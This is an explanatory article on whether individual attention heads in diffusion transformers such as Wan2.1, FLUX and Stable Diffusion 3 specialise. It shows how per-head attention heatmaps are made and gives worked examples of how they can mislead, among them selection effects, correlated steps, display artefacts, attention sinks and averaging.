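# Do individual attention heads in diffusion transformers specialise, and how should pictures of them be read?

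## What is an attention head in a diffusion transformer, and what would it mean for one to specialise?

A diffusion transformer, or DiT, is a neural network that generates an image or video by removing noise over many steps. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the design as a replacement for the U-Net, the convolutional network used in earlier diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion 1 and 2. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes DiTs and their variants as a dominant family of generative architectures. This family includes the image models Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image, and the video model Wan.

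Like every transformer, a diffusion transformer (DiT) contains many attention heads, which are small computations that run side by side and set how much each part of the picture takes from the other parts and from the prompt. Each head produces a table of weights that a programmer can draw as a heatmap over the picture. These heatmaps often look very different from head to head. In *Attention of a Kiss*, Cole and Grierson (2025) saw some heads of Wan2.1 focus on the object in the foreground while others followed the background. Whether such differences show that each head has a job depends on what a head computes and on what "having a job" means, since the phrase covers at least three different claims.

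### From noise to a picture

Most DiTs work on a latent, a grid of numbers smaller than the image's pixel grid. A separate network, the autoencoder, compresses the image into a latent and turns the finished latent back into pixels. In Peebles and Xie's models, a 256 × 256 image becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers at each point. The DiT cuts this grid into square patches and converts each patch into a vector, called a latent token. Patches two points wide give 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. In FLUX, a 1024 × 1024 image becomes 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens, according to *FreeFlux* (2025), a study of that model's layers.

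In a video model, tokens span time as well as height and width. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on the Wan models, describes an autoencoder that shrinks a clip fourfold in time and eightfold in height and width. The DiT then divides the result into patches two points high and two wide, so an 81-frame clip at 1280 × 720 becomes 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. Each token keeps its place in the frame throughout, so we can lay a head's weights over the picture.

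For training, the developers take the latent x of a real image and mix it with random noise ε. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mix the two along a straight line:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

Here t runs from 0 (clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives z, t and the text, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, runs the network, moves the latent a small step against the predicted direction, and repeats. These details vary between papers. Peebles and Xie trained their network to predict the noise itself, and in the Wan report t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean image).

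A head uses the same weights at every denoising step, while its input gets less and less noisy. DiT-XL, the largest model Peebles and Xie trained, has 28 blocks with 16 heads each, or 448 heads. Over the 250 steps they used for evaluation, those heads compute 112,000 attention maps for a single image.

### What one head computes

The tokens pass through a stack of blocks on the way from patches to prediction. Each block contains attention followed by a small feed-forward network. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so information can pass between tokens only through attention.

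A head has three learned matrices, its projections. They turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors of length d. Stacking these vectors as rows gives the matrices Q, K and V, and the head then computes, in the notation of Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, with its indices left out:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

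O = AV

The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have many components. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their total, which gives the attention map A, whose rows contain positive weights that sum to one. For example, if there are two keys with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The output O gives each token an average of the values, weighted by that token's row of A.

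The block then joins the outputs of its n heads end to end and multiplies the result by an output matrix W. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), a textbook, writes this step in a second form that matters for everything about single heads:

Concat(O₁, …, Oₙ)W = O₁W₁ + O₂W₂ + … + OₙWₙ

Each Wᵢ is the slice of W that multiplies the output of head i, so each head adds a separate term to the sum. In Peebles and Xie's preferred design, the block scales this sum by a gate that depends on t and adds it to the residual stream, the running representation of each token that every attention layer and feed-forward network adds to. In DiT-XL, the residual stream holds 1,152 numbers per token and each head outputs 72 numbers per token, so one head can change a token's representation in only 72 independent directions.

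A heatmap of A shows where a head's weights lie, but what the head contributes also depends on V and Wᵢ, which the heatmap doesn't show. Later layers receive the heads' contributions only as a sum, which doesn't record which head supplied what. Two heads can add nearly the same vector, or opposite vectors that cancel.

### Where the text comes in

Peebles and Xie's models took a class label, such as a breed of dog, and used it to scale and shift every token in the same way. In a text prompt, however, a word such as "cat" should affect some regions of the image and not others. A text encoder, which is a separate language model, therefore turns the prompt into a sequence of text tokens, and the DiT uses attention to take information from them. There are two main ways to do this.

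In cross-attention, the queries come from the image tokens and the keys and values from the text tokens. *PixArt-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) places a cross-attention layer in each DiT block, between the self-attention layer, where image tokens exchange information with one another, and the feed-forward network. The model takes 120 text tokens, and Wan uses the same mechanism with 512. Every block uses the same fixed text encoding. Because such a block has two sets of heads, "head 7 of block 20" is ambiguous unless the layer is also specified.

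Joint attention puts text and image tokens into one sequence and lets each token attend to all the others. Esser and colleagues gave the two kinds of token separate projections and feed-forward networks, and joined them only for the attention operation. Text tokens also change from block to block, because they take in content from the image. FLUX has 19 of these double-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks in which text and image tokens share weights. The model then discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens, as Batifol, Diagne and colleagues explain in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025). The design is still in use, for example in the model described in the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

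The attention matrix of a joint head has four parts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, give the sizes for FLUX at 512 × 512 pixels, where 512 text tokens meet 1,024 image tokens:

| Part | Queries from | Keys from | Size | Content moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text to text | text | text | 512 × 512 | among the text tokens |
| Text to image | text | image | 512 × 1,024 | from the image into the text tokens |
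| Image to text | image | text | 1,024 × 512 | from the text into the image tokens |
| Image to image | image | image | 1,024 × 1,024 | among the image tokens |

Each part is named from query to key, but information moves from key to query. In the "image to text" part, image queries attend to text keys, so this is the part that carries information from the prompt into the picture. Zhang and colleagues treat it as equivalent to cross-attention.

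The image-to-text part of joint attention plays a similar role to cross-attention, but their weights are not directly comparable. In cross-attention, each image token spreads a total weight of one over the text tokens alone, so even a patch of empty sky must place all its weight on the prompt. In joint attention, the same total covers both text and image tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, measured the split in Qwen-Image on the short prompts of the GenEval benchmark. Averaged over heads, blocks and steps, image tokens placed about 24 per cent of their weight on text. The text columns also represent something different in joint attention. In a late block, the column for "cat" belongs to a vector that has already mixed with the image and the other words, and only its position still ties it to the original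 word.

Many models also use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. Every head therefore runs twice per step, once in the conditional pass and once in the unconditional pass, and has a separate map for each. Guidance-distilled models such as FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] are an exception because they learned to produce the guided prediction in one pass.

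### Why heads can differ, and why they need not

A single attention head gives each token one set of weights, so it produces only one average per token. A token on the edge of a cat's ear may have to combine information about the colour of the neighbouring fur and the meaning of a word in the prompt, and one average would blur the two. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, therefore used eight heads with different learned projections, which lets the model draw on different positions and features at once. Each head is narrower, so the total computation stays close to that of one full-width head.

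Heads can behave differently because each has its own projections, and they are likely to because their weights start at different random values. If two heads started with all their weights identical, they would receive identical updates during training and stay the same. But the usual training objective measures only the error of the final prediction. It doesn't reward heads for dividing the work neatly, or penalise two heads for doing the same thing or one for doing almost nothing. The numbering of heads is also arbitrary, since swapping heads 3 and 7 of a block, together with their slices of the output matrix, doesn't change the function the block computes.

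*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) concluded that, in language models, a few specialised heads contributed most to performance and the rest could be removed. This does not settle the question for DiTs, which are a different kind of transformer, but it makes it unsafe to assume that all 12 or 16 heads in a block have roles worth naming.

### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that a head specialises can mean that its attention map keeps the same kind of shape across prompts, random seeds and denoising steps. Testing this requires many maps and a way to measure how similar they are.

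Saying that a head specialises can also mean concept association: the head's activity or influence is associated with a nameable visual property, such as colour or style. To test this, a researcher must either compare prompts or images with and without the property, or vary the head's influence and see which property changes.

In the strictest sense, a head specialises if changing it changes a specific property of the output more than changing comparable heads does. The comparison is needed because disturbing almost any part of a network may alter the picture somewhat. Evidence for this causal role comes from interventions such as ablation, which removes or neutralises a component.

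None of these implies another. We can show this with a hypothetical head in the last block of a joint-attention model, by giving it three different sets of weights in turn.

Suppose first that the head's queries and keys depend only on position, and that each image token puts nearly all its weight on the token to its left. The attention map is then a diagonal stripe for every prompt, seed and step. Suppose also that the head's slice of the output matrix is close to zero. The head then has a consistent pattern but contributes almost nothing. Its activity also doesn't correlate with any visual property, because it never varies.

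A head can also show concept association without the other two. Imagine a head with the same empty output slice but different queries and keys. Its map has no repeatable shape, but the total weight on the text tokens rises whenever the prompt describes a night scene. A researcher who sorted a thousand prompts by this head's activity would find the night scenes at one end and might well name it the darkness head. Removing it would leave those scenes as dark as before, because other heads make them dark.

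In the last version, every token has the same value vector v, and the head has a substantial output slice. Each row of A sums to one, so the weighted average is v whatever the weights are. The map can be noise that changes with every seed without affecting the output. The head adds the same constant vector to every image token, and because the final layer turns each token back into a patch, that vector puts the same small pattern into every patch of the latent. Suppose this pattern cancels a faint grid left by the rest of the network. Removing the head then makes the grid appear, in watercolours and night photographs alike, while removing any other head in the block does not. The head has a specific causal role, although its map has no stable shape and its activity is not correlated with colour, lighting, style or anything else a prompt might mention.

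Real heads are unlikely to be this pure, but published claims use similar vocabulary for different kinds of evidence. When Ahn and colleagues write that "specific heads govern distinct visual concepts", their evidence is how images change when they perturb single heads of Stable Diffusion 3 and steer generation away from the perturbed result. This is evidence about a head's influence on the image, but not about what its attention maps look like. Zhang and colleagues instead start from the weight that image tokens give to a concept word. Cole and Grierson looked at the heatmaps and offer their observations as a source of intuition, not as proof of how the model works.

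## How is a grid of per-head maps made, and what does one cell show?

Cole and Grierson's grid of heads comes from a single generated clip. They used the smaller of the two Wan2.1 text-to-video models, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The prompt describes "a cat playing with a soccer ball in front of the Eiffel Tower", followed by quality words such as "realistic" and "8k". They ran 25 denoising steps from random seed 58 and got 61 frames of 480 × 832 pixels. The model card, Wan-AI's *Wan2.1*, lists 30 blocks and 12 heads. Each block has 12 self-attention heads and 12 cross-attention heads, and the tool draws only the cross-attention heads.

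### From the running model to a heatmap

Cole and Grierson put a Python wrapper around the model's cross-attention layers. While the model generates the clip, the wrapper intercepts each attention computation and stores the weights. A tool has to store them during generation because the model doesn't keep them. In a user's copy of Alibaba's Wan code on Hugging Face, the attention function takes queries, keys and values and returns only the mixed values, so a tool has to use the queries and keys to compute the map separately.

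The stored tensor has five axes:

steps × blocks × heads × prompt tokens × video positions

The last axis is a flat list of the model's latent tokens. Wan's autoencoder compresses the first frame alone and the other 60 in groups of four, which makes 16 latent frames. Each token covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a latent frame is 30 tokens high and 52 wide, and the clip has 16 × 30 × 52 = 24,960 tokens.

To draw a map, the user picks a token such as "cat", then a step, a block and a head. These choices select 24,960 attention weights. The tool reshapes them into 16 frames of 30 × 52, scales the result to the size of the output video and colours it, with brighter colours for larger weights. This produces a short heatmap video, so a panel in a printed grid can show only a single frame or an average over the frames.

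Stretching the map smooths it but adds no detail. Each number still covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels and, after the first frame, four frames of video. A cat's tail 16 pixels wide is one position across, so a head can match an outline only roughly. The colours also depend on whether all panels share one scale, which Cole and Grierson don't state. If each panel has its own scale, a head whose weights run from 0.001 to 0.002 looks as vivid as one whose weights run from 0.1 to 0.9.

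With 25 steps, 30 blocks and 12 heads per block, one token has 9,000 maps, or about 225 million numbers. The weights for all 512 text positions would come to about 115 billion numbers, which would need 230 gigabytes of storage at two bytes each. Cole and Grierson list the demand for GPU memory among the method's limitations. The larger Wan2.1 model has 40 blocks with 40 heads each, so the same 25 steps would give 40,000 maps per token.

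These counts cover only one of the two passes the model makes at each step for classifier-free guidance. The other pass uses a negative prompt, a list of things to avoid, such as "static" and "blurred details". That prompt doesn't contain the word "cat", so the pass yields no "cat" map.

### What Cole and Grierson saw

The grid covers only block 15, with a column for each of the 12 heads and a row for each of the 25 steps, or 300 panels in total. Cole and Grierson warn that it "may be too dense for casual inspection". They report that individual heads behave consistently across steps. Head 7's pattern follows the cat's outline at every step, and head 10's is "more global". They also say that some heads appear "significantly more responsive or discriminative than others", but they don't name these heads or measure the difference.

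"More global" is a loose description that would fit both a head that spreads its weight evenly over the frame and one whose map is bright on the background. Cole and Grierson also don't state whether they number heads from zero or one, so someone repeating the work would have to check both the seventh and eighth columns for the outline.

Another set of grids shows the "cat" map in all 30 blocks at the first, middle and final steps. Attention becomes more focused on the cat as the steps progress. Within a step, it is diffuse in the early blocks, tightens around the cat in the middle blocks and broadens slightly towards the end. Block 15 is one of the middle blocks, where attention is tightest, so its heads may look tidier than those of an average block.

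The other set follows block 15 through all 25 steps, with one grid for the first frame of the video and one for the last. The maps are sharp in both. By step 6 the cat is recognisable in them, although it isn't yet visible in the noisy intermediate video. Cole and Grierson infer that the model settles the composition early.

That comparison may make the maps look more revealing than they are, because Cole and Grierson compared them only with the noisy output. The model predicts a direction v at every step, and in the notation of *Wan*, xₜ + (1 − t)v is its current estimate of the finished latent. Decoding that estimate gives a much less noisy image, in which the cat might have been just as recognisable at step 6 as in the maps.

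They describe their readings of these two sets as exploratory and qualitative, and call those of the head grid "notable patterns". In the main part of the paper, they tried other prompts. The maps for "cat", "ball" and "Eiffel" each highlighted the matching object, while the map for "kiss" showed a less precise cluster around the lips. Some maps were noisy or unintelligible, especially for abstract words, and in long prompts the maps of several words often overlapped. But the observations about single heads all come from the one clip with the cat and the ball.

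### Which way the softmax runs

In Alibaba's code, the cross-attention layer computes the queries from the video tokens, and the keys and values from the text. Cole and Grierson's 2025 paper reverses these roles, describing the prompt tokens as the queries and the video as the keys. Taken literally, this would mean that the word "cat" spreads a total weight of one over the 24,960 video positions. Their 2026 follow-up on the same model, *AttentionBender*, describes the roles as they are in the code.

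Each video position's attention weights over the text tokens therefore sum to one. The map for "cat" contains one weight from each of 24,960 softmaxes, one per video position. The 2025 tool most likely stored the model's own weights and the paper only mislabelled the two sides, though the order of the axes in the stored tensor isn't enough to confirm this.

The direction determines which weights must fall when another rises. Suppose the text has only three tokens: an article, "cat" and an end marker. The table gives one head's scores at two video positions.

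| Position | Score for "cat" | Score for article | Score for end token | Weight on "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.26 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

The weight for "cat" at A is e² / (e² + e⁰ + e³) = 7.39 / 28.47 = 0.26. At B, it is e / (e + 1 + 1) = 2.72 / 4.72 = 0.58. B has a lower score for "cat" but is more than twice as bright, because the end token takes 0.71 of the weight at A. If the softmax ran over these two positions instead, as the 2025 wording implies, the scores of 2 and 1 would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and A would be brighter.

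So a bright position is one where "cat" scored high relative to the other text tokens. A dark position can mean that "cat" scored low there, or that it scored high but another token scored higher. You can't tell these cases apart from a heatmap of "cat" alone. In this example, the end token behaves at A like an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of content.

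Padding also appears to compete for weight in the softmax, because Alibaba's code fills every prompt up to 512 text positions with zeros and doesn't pass the prompt's true length to the attention function. If we add 480 padding positions with a score of 0 to the example, the weight on "cat" falls to 0.015 at A and 0.006 at B, and A becomes the brighter position again. A trained head may give padding much lower scores, which would make the effect small. This would be easy to check, since the same softmax includes the weights on the padding.

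In head 7, attention runs from the video positions to the word "cat", not the other way round. Positions along the cat's edge give the word more of their text weight than other positions do.

In Wan, the text encoding is the same at every step, and the cross-attention layer computes keys and values from it without using the time step. Head 7 of block 15 therefore has one value vector for "cat", which is the same everywhere in the video and at all 25 steps. Multiplying this vector by the head's slice of the output matrix gives one fixed vector in the residual stream. Each number in the head's "cat" map is how much of that fixed vector the head adds at the corresponding position.

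The panel shows how much of the vector each place receives, but not the vector's length or its effect on later layers. The keys are also fixed, so the 25 panels in a column can differ only because the video gets less noisy, which changes the queries.

### Whether the map places the object

A bright patch over the cat suggests that the word determines where the model puts the cat. Cole and Grierson's *AttentionBender* can test this by changing the maps during generation. After the softmax, the tool reshapes a map into frames and shifts, scales, rotates, flips, blurs, sharpens or amplifies each one. The model then multiplies the altered map by the values. Cole and Grierson made 4,560 videos this way with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using five prompts, three seeds per prompt and 10 steps per video.

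When Cole and Grierson shifted the maps of all tokens together, the main content of the scene moved in the same direction, but the subject often smeared or broke apart. Scaling the maps by 1.04 changed the size of a ship slightly, and larger factors deformed it. Flipping the maps vertically didn't turn a horse upside down. The eyes and mane stayed recognisable, but the nose looked like a hoof. They conclude that cross-attention influences roughly where content appears but doesn't determine the object's shape.

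In the experiment that bears most directly on the "cat" map, the researchers changed the map of a single word. Even when they heavily transformed the map of the main noun, the video often stayed close to the original. They suggest that the text encoder has already spread information about the noun to the other tokens, and that self-attention and the feed-forward layers spread it further. If so, the "cat" map can outline the cat accurately without being what keeps the cat in place.

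Changes to the first three steps affected layout more than changes to the last three. Changes to blocks 13 to 18 had more effect than changes to the first six or last six blocks, which fits the tightening in the middle blocks of the 2025 grids.

Cole and Grierson write that they rescaled the altered maps so that the weights summed to one again, but the configuration in their appendix has this option switched off. Their amplification results fit the appendix better. Multiplying the weights of all tokens by the same factor and then rescaling them would have no effect, yet they saw duller surfaces at factors below 1 and stronger texture above 1. Without rescaling, bending one word's map also changes how much text content a position receives in total, so these runs don't separate where the word has influence from how strong that influence is.

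The tool can restrict a change to certain tokens, steps or blocks, but not to one head, so the experiments don't test the claim about head 7. Its successor, described in *Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026), can't target individual heads either. It runs at about 15 frames per second, displays attention maps live, and can also alter self-attention and the feed-forward network, down to single hidden neurons. In one example, Cole and colleagues varied the strength of the tokens "purple tulip" between 0 and 1, which changed the flower's colour but not the composition.

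### What averaging removes

Each word has 9,000 maps, too many to look through, so the tool can also average them over any of the axes. The most condensed picture in the 2025 paper averages the "cat" map over all heads, blocks and steps. Cole and Grierson note that it gives a broad sense of where the token attends but loses the nuance of the other views. Head 7 of block 15 supplies 25 of the 9,000 maps, less than 0.3 per cent, so even a perfectly sharp outline from that head would be invisible in the average.

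Averaging over heads can produce a shape that no head has. Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.6 on "cat" along the edge of the animal and 0.1 inside it, and another head does the opposite. The average is 0.35 in both places, which looks like an evenly filled silhouette. The model multiplies each head's map by that head's own values, which may point in quite different directions, and never computes this average.

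Averaging over blocks mixes the tight maps of the middle blocks with the diffuse maps of the blocks before and after them. The viewer can't tell whether a soft edge comes from 30 soft maps or from a few sharp maps and many nearly flat ones. Averaging over steps hides when the shape appeared. If the cat's position shifted between step 2 and step 8, the picture would show a faint second cat where the finished video has none.

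Averaging over frames removes movement. If the cat crosses a position during 2 of the 16 latent frames, and that position has a weight of 0.8 in those frames and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.1, the same as a background position with a weight of 0.1 throughout. A running cat therefore leaves a faint streak while a sitting cat stays bright, even if the head gives both the same weight in each frame.

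Averages are still useful for quickly checking that a word's attention falls on the right object, and they smooth out random differences between maps. A claim about one head should use an average of that head's maps alone, taken over whatever the claim is meant to cover, such as prompts or seeds.

### The matching slice in a joint-attention model

FLUX and Qwen-Image have no separate text attention, so the programmer has to cut the map out of a larger attention matrix. The map for "cat" is the part of that token's column that falls in the image-token rows. For FLUX at 512 × 512 pixels, this gives 1,024 numbers, which form a 32 × 32 picture.

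These numbers aren't yet comparable with Wan's, because the image tokens share the softmax and take weight away from the text. We can correct this by dividing each text token's weight by the total weight that position gives to text. The result is exactly what a softmax over the text tokens alone would produce from the same scores.

The correction can change which position is brightest. Suppose one image position puts 0.06 of its attention on "cat" and 0.10 on all the text, including "cat", while another puts 0.12 on "cat" and 0.40 on all the text. The second is brighter in the raw map. Dividing by the text total gives 0.60 and 0.30, so the first is brighter in the corrected map. The raw map is the right one for judging how much of the head's output at a position comes from "cat", and the corrected map is the right one for comparing with Wan. A careful author would label which map a figure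 shows.

Wan's own image-to-video model doesn't need this correction, although its cross-attention heads also read from a reference image. The weights on the text still sum to one because, in Alibaba's code, each head computes one softmax over the text and a separate one over 257 image tokens, then adds the two outputs.

A joint head also contains the reverse slice, the row of "cat" across the image columns. In this slice the prompt token is the query, as in the 2025 description. The two slices of the same head can look quite different. Wan's cross-attention has no such row because its text tokens never attend to the video tokens.

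## How can a grid of head maps mislead its reader?

Cole and Grierson picked out head 7 for following the outline and head 10 for being "more global", based on 300 panels of one cat. Both descriptions may be right, but several ordinary errors, each with its own check, could lead a careful viewer to them even if they were wrong.

### Choosing the head after seeing the maps

Suppose a lenient viewer would label any given head "outline" by chance 5 per cent of the time. If the heads are independent, the probability that at least one of the 12 gets that label is 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. Among all 360 cross-attention heads in the model, we should expect 360 × 0.05 = 18 such labels, whether or not the heads are independent.

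The viewer also usually picks the label after seeing the maps. If each of five labels ("outline", "global", "background", "left side" and "face only") would fit 5 per cent of heads by chance, 12 heads offer 60 chances of a match, and the probability of at least one match rises to 95 per cent.

Researchers can guard against chance matches by finding a pattern in one set of clips and testing it in another. If head 7 seems to follow outlines in the cat clip, the researcher fixes the head, the word and the definition of an outline, then generates new clips. A head that matched by luck has a 5 per cent chance of matching again in one new clip, and a 0.25 per cent chance of matching in both of two new clips. The researcher can also test all 360 heads at once, but this requires a stricter threshold. The simplest correction is to divide the usual 0.05 by 360, which gives 0.00014.

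### Counting steps as confirmations

Head 7 showed its pattern at all 25 steps, but those steps are not independent evidence. Each step starts from the latent that the previous step produced, with the same prompt, seed and keys, so neighbouring maps will tend to look alike whatever the head does.

*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar kind of persistence in two image DiTs, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, by comparing which token received the most attention at different steps. Between neighbouring steps, the overlap was 79 per cent in FLUX.1 and 76 per cent in Z-Image. Across a whole stage of denoising, it fell to 61 and 54 per cent.

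We can roughly estimate how much such dependence reduces the effective sample size. If each step's score has a correlation of ρ with the previous one, and the correlation fades geometrically, then n steps carry about as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, 25 steps are equivalent to 25 × 0.2/1.8, or about 2.8. All 25 steps also show the same cat in the same scene, so the sample size for a claim about what head 7 does in general is the number of clips. The researcher should average the score over the steps and frames of each clip and compare one number per clip.

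The clips should also come from different kinds of prompt. Li and colleagues ran their models on the short prompts of GenEval and the longer, denser ones of DPG-Bench. The same heads concentrated their attention in both cases, with a correlation above 0.98 between the two sets of head-by-head measurements, but the positions they concentrated on were much less stable. In FLUX.1, the top position varied widely from prompt to prompt for 6.8 per cent of heads on GenEval and 92.2 per cent on DPG-Bench. A pattern that looks fixed on ten short prompts could therefore move on long ones.

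### Edges that the display adds

Cole and Grierson enlarge each 30 × 52 map to the size of the video, but don't name the interpolation method. Some methods can add a rim that isn't in the data. Bicubic interpolation, for example, fits a curve through four neighbouring cells along each axis, and the curve overshoots where the values jump.

A row of cells that crosses from the background into an evenly filled cat might have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. A common version of the method computes the point halfway between the first two cat cells by giving the four nearest cells weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Those cells hold 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the result is 17/16, or about 1.06. This gives the cat a rim about 6 per cent brighter than its interior, with a slightly too dark band just outside it. If each panel has its own colour scale, even this small difference can look obvious.

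A rainbow palette can also make a ring appear in a smooth blob that has none. The blob's values fall gradually from centre to edge, and the palette gives the middle values their own hue.

To rule out these display effects, we can draw each original cell as a flat grey square, use one brightness scale for all 12 heads, and print each panel's minimum and maximum. A ring that disappears in this version came from the display.

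### A ring left by another token

A ring in the raw weights can still mislead, because each position's attention is divided among the text tokens. The table gives made-up scores for one head and a two-token text, "cat" and an end token.

| Position | Score for "cat" | Score for end token | Weight on "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the cat | 3 | 4 | 0.27 |
| Edge of the cat | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
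| Background | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |

The score for "cat" is highest inside the animal, but the map shows a bright ring along the animal's edge because the end token takes most of the attention in the interior. The head does add more of its "cat" vector along the edge, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that it matches the word "cat" with edges.

Plotting the raw scores for "cat" doesn't quite solve the problem. Adding the same number to every score at one position leaves the weights there unchanged, so a score of 3 at one position isn't strictly comparable with a score of 2 at another. Differences between tokens are comparable, and we can recover them from the map because the logarithm of the ratio of two weights equals the difference between their scores. For "cat" against the end token, this gives −1 inside, 2 at the edge and −2 in the background. We can check the ring by repeating the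 comparison against several tokens, including "ball", the article and the padding. If the ring appears only against the end token, that token is responsible for it.

Attention sinks make this a practical problem. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) looked for the sink, meaning the most attended token, in each head of Stable Diffusion 3. In layer 12, that token received 9.5 per cent of all attention on average. The sequence has more than 4,200 tokens, so an equal share would be about 0.02 per cent. The sink was a text token in 47,999 of 48,000 records.

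In FLUX.1, Li and colleagues found that text position 7 was the top sink in 13 per cent of heads, and the bottom-left corner of the image in 3 per cent. Each location causes a different problem for someone looking at heatmaps:

- A corner sink can hide the rest of an image-to-image map. If the corner has a weight of 0.4, the object 0.004 and the background 0.002, a linear colour scale shows the object at 1 per cent of full brightness. Masking the corner before setting the scale brings the object back.
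- A text sink can make a word look important because of its place in the prompt. Rewording the prompt so that the word lands in another position tests for this.

### Large weights on small values

A heatmap of attention weights also leaves out the value vectors that the weights multiply. Suppose a head gives the end token a weight of 0.9 and "cat" a weight of 0.1, but the end token's value vector has length 0.1 and that of "cat" has length 5. The end token then contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the head's output, and "cat" contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, more than five times as long. Yet "cat" would look unimportant in the heatmap.

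Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product. With W for the head's slice of the output matrix, the contribution of token j at position i is:

‖Aᵢⱼ vⱼW‖ = Aᵢⱼ ‖vⱼW‖

They applied this to BERT, a language model with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT's separator token gets very large weights, and earlier researchers had suspected that heads attend to it in order to do nothing. The new measure supported this, since the separator's contributions were small. Its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), while for ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. So the weights were most misleading for the tokens that received the most attention.

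This objection doesn't affect claims about the shape of a single map. A head in Wan has one fixed value vector for "cat", so correcting for the vector's length multiplies the whole map by one number, and a ring in the map is still a ring. The correction does matter when we compare "cat" with another word, or head 7 with head 10, because the multiplier differs between words and between heads.

Vector lengths also don't show direction. If "cat" and the end token have nearly the same vector, the ring in the map doesn't correspond to a ring in what the head adds. Checking this requires the head's full output at each position, not only one word's share of it.

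### Outputs as a better source of maps

In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) made maps from attention outputs and tested them against hand-labelled objects. They added tokens to FLUX for concepts such as "cat" and "sky". These tokens attend to the image and to each other, but the image tokens don't attend to them, so the picture stays the same. In each layer, the method takes the dot product between the attention output of every image patch and that of every concept. A softmax over the concepts then gives each patch a score for "cat", and the final map averages several layers.

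Helbling and colleagues added noise to the latents of real photographs and turned the maps into solid regions marking objects. The scores below are mean intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions as a percentage of the area covered by at least one of them.

| Test set | Images | Raw FLUX cross-attention | ConceptAttention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-Segmentation | 4,276 | 59.90 | 71.04 |
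| PascalVOC, one class per image | 930 | 54.77 | 76.45 |
| PascalVOC, several classes | 1,449 | 27.04 | 51.39 |

The gap is widest in relative terms when an image contains several kinds of object, which is also when overlapping word maps cause the most trouble. Value vectors alone did worse than raw attention, scoring about 30 on ImageNet-Segmentation. The improvement therefore comes from the mixture that attention produces, not from replacing weights with values. Part of it also depends on how the concept vectors are built. Preventing the concepts from attending to each other lowered the score from 71.04 to 61.96.

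These results are good evidence that a raw attention map poorly reflects the location information an attention layer contains. They aren't evidence about single heads, because the method combines all the heads in a layer and then averages ten layers. The added tokens can't influence the image, so a sharp "cat" map shows that the information is present, but not how the model used the word in the prompt. The published version by Helbling and colleagues reports that the method extends to video generation. But the method relies on layers that process text and image together, so it doesn't carry over directly to Wan's cross-attention.

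### Turning "follows the outline" into a score

Cole and Grierson give no number for how closely head 7 follows the cat. To get one, we could run a segmentation model on the finished clip to mark the cat's pixels in each frame, then shrink each mask to the 30 × 52 grid. Cells on or next to the cat's boundary form an edge band, and the rest are either inside or outside the cat.

An obvious score is the share of the map's total weight that falls in the band, divided by the band's share of the area. But a solid silhouette does well on this measure too, because its border is brighter than most of the frame. A stricter score compares the average weight m in the band with the brighter of the other two regions:

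E = m(edge) / max(m(inside), m(outside))

E exceeds 1 only if the edge is brighter than both the inside and the outside. The table shows both scores for three invented maps, with 80 cells in the band, 200 inside and 1,280 outside.

| Map | Edge | Inside | Outside | Weight share ÷ area share | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Solid cat | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
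| Flat | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A score of 3 is hard to interpret without knowing what other maps would score, such as head 7's maps for other tokens. If its map for "ball" or the article also traces the cat, the head may respond to visible edges in general rather than to the word "cat" specifically. A similar score for the "cat" map against the edge of the ball or the tower would also suggest this.

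A second comparison uses copies of the cat's mask shifted to other places in the frame. Blotchy maps, or maps that are always bright in the centre, can get a high E by chance, and the shifted masks show how often this happens. If 3 of 99 shifted masks score at least as high as the real one, the estimated probability of such a match is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 4 per cent. It helps to choose the head in advance, because reaching the threshold of 0.00014 for a search through all 360 heads would take at least 7,199 shifts, and a frame has only 1,560 positions.

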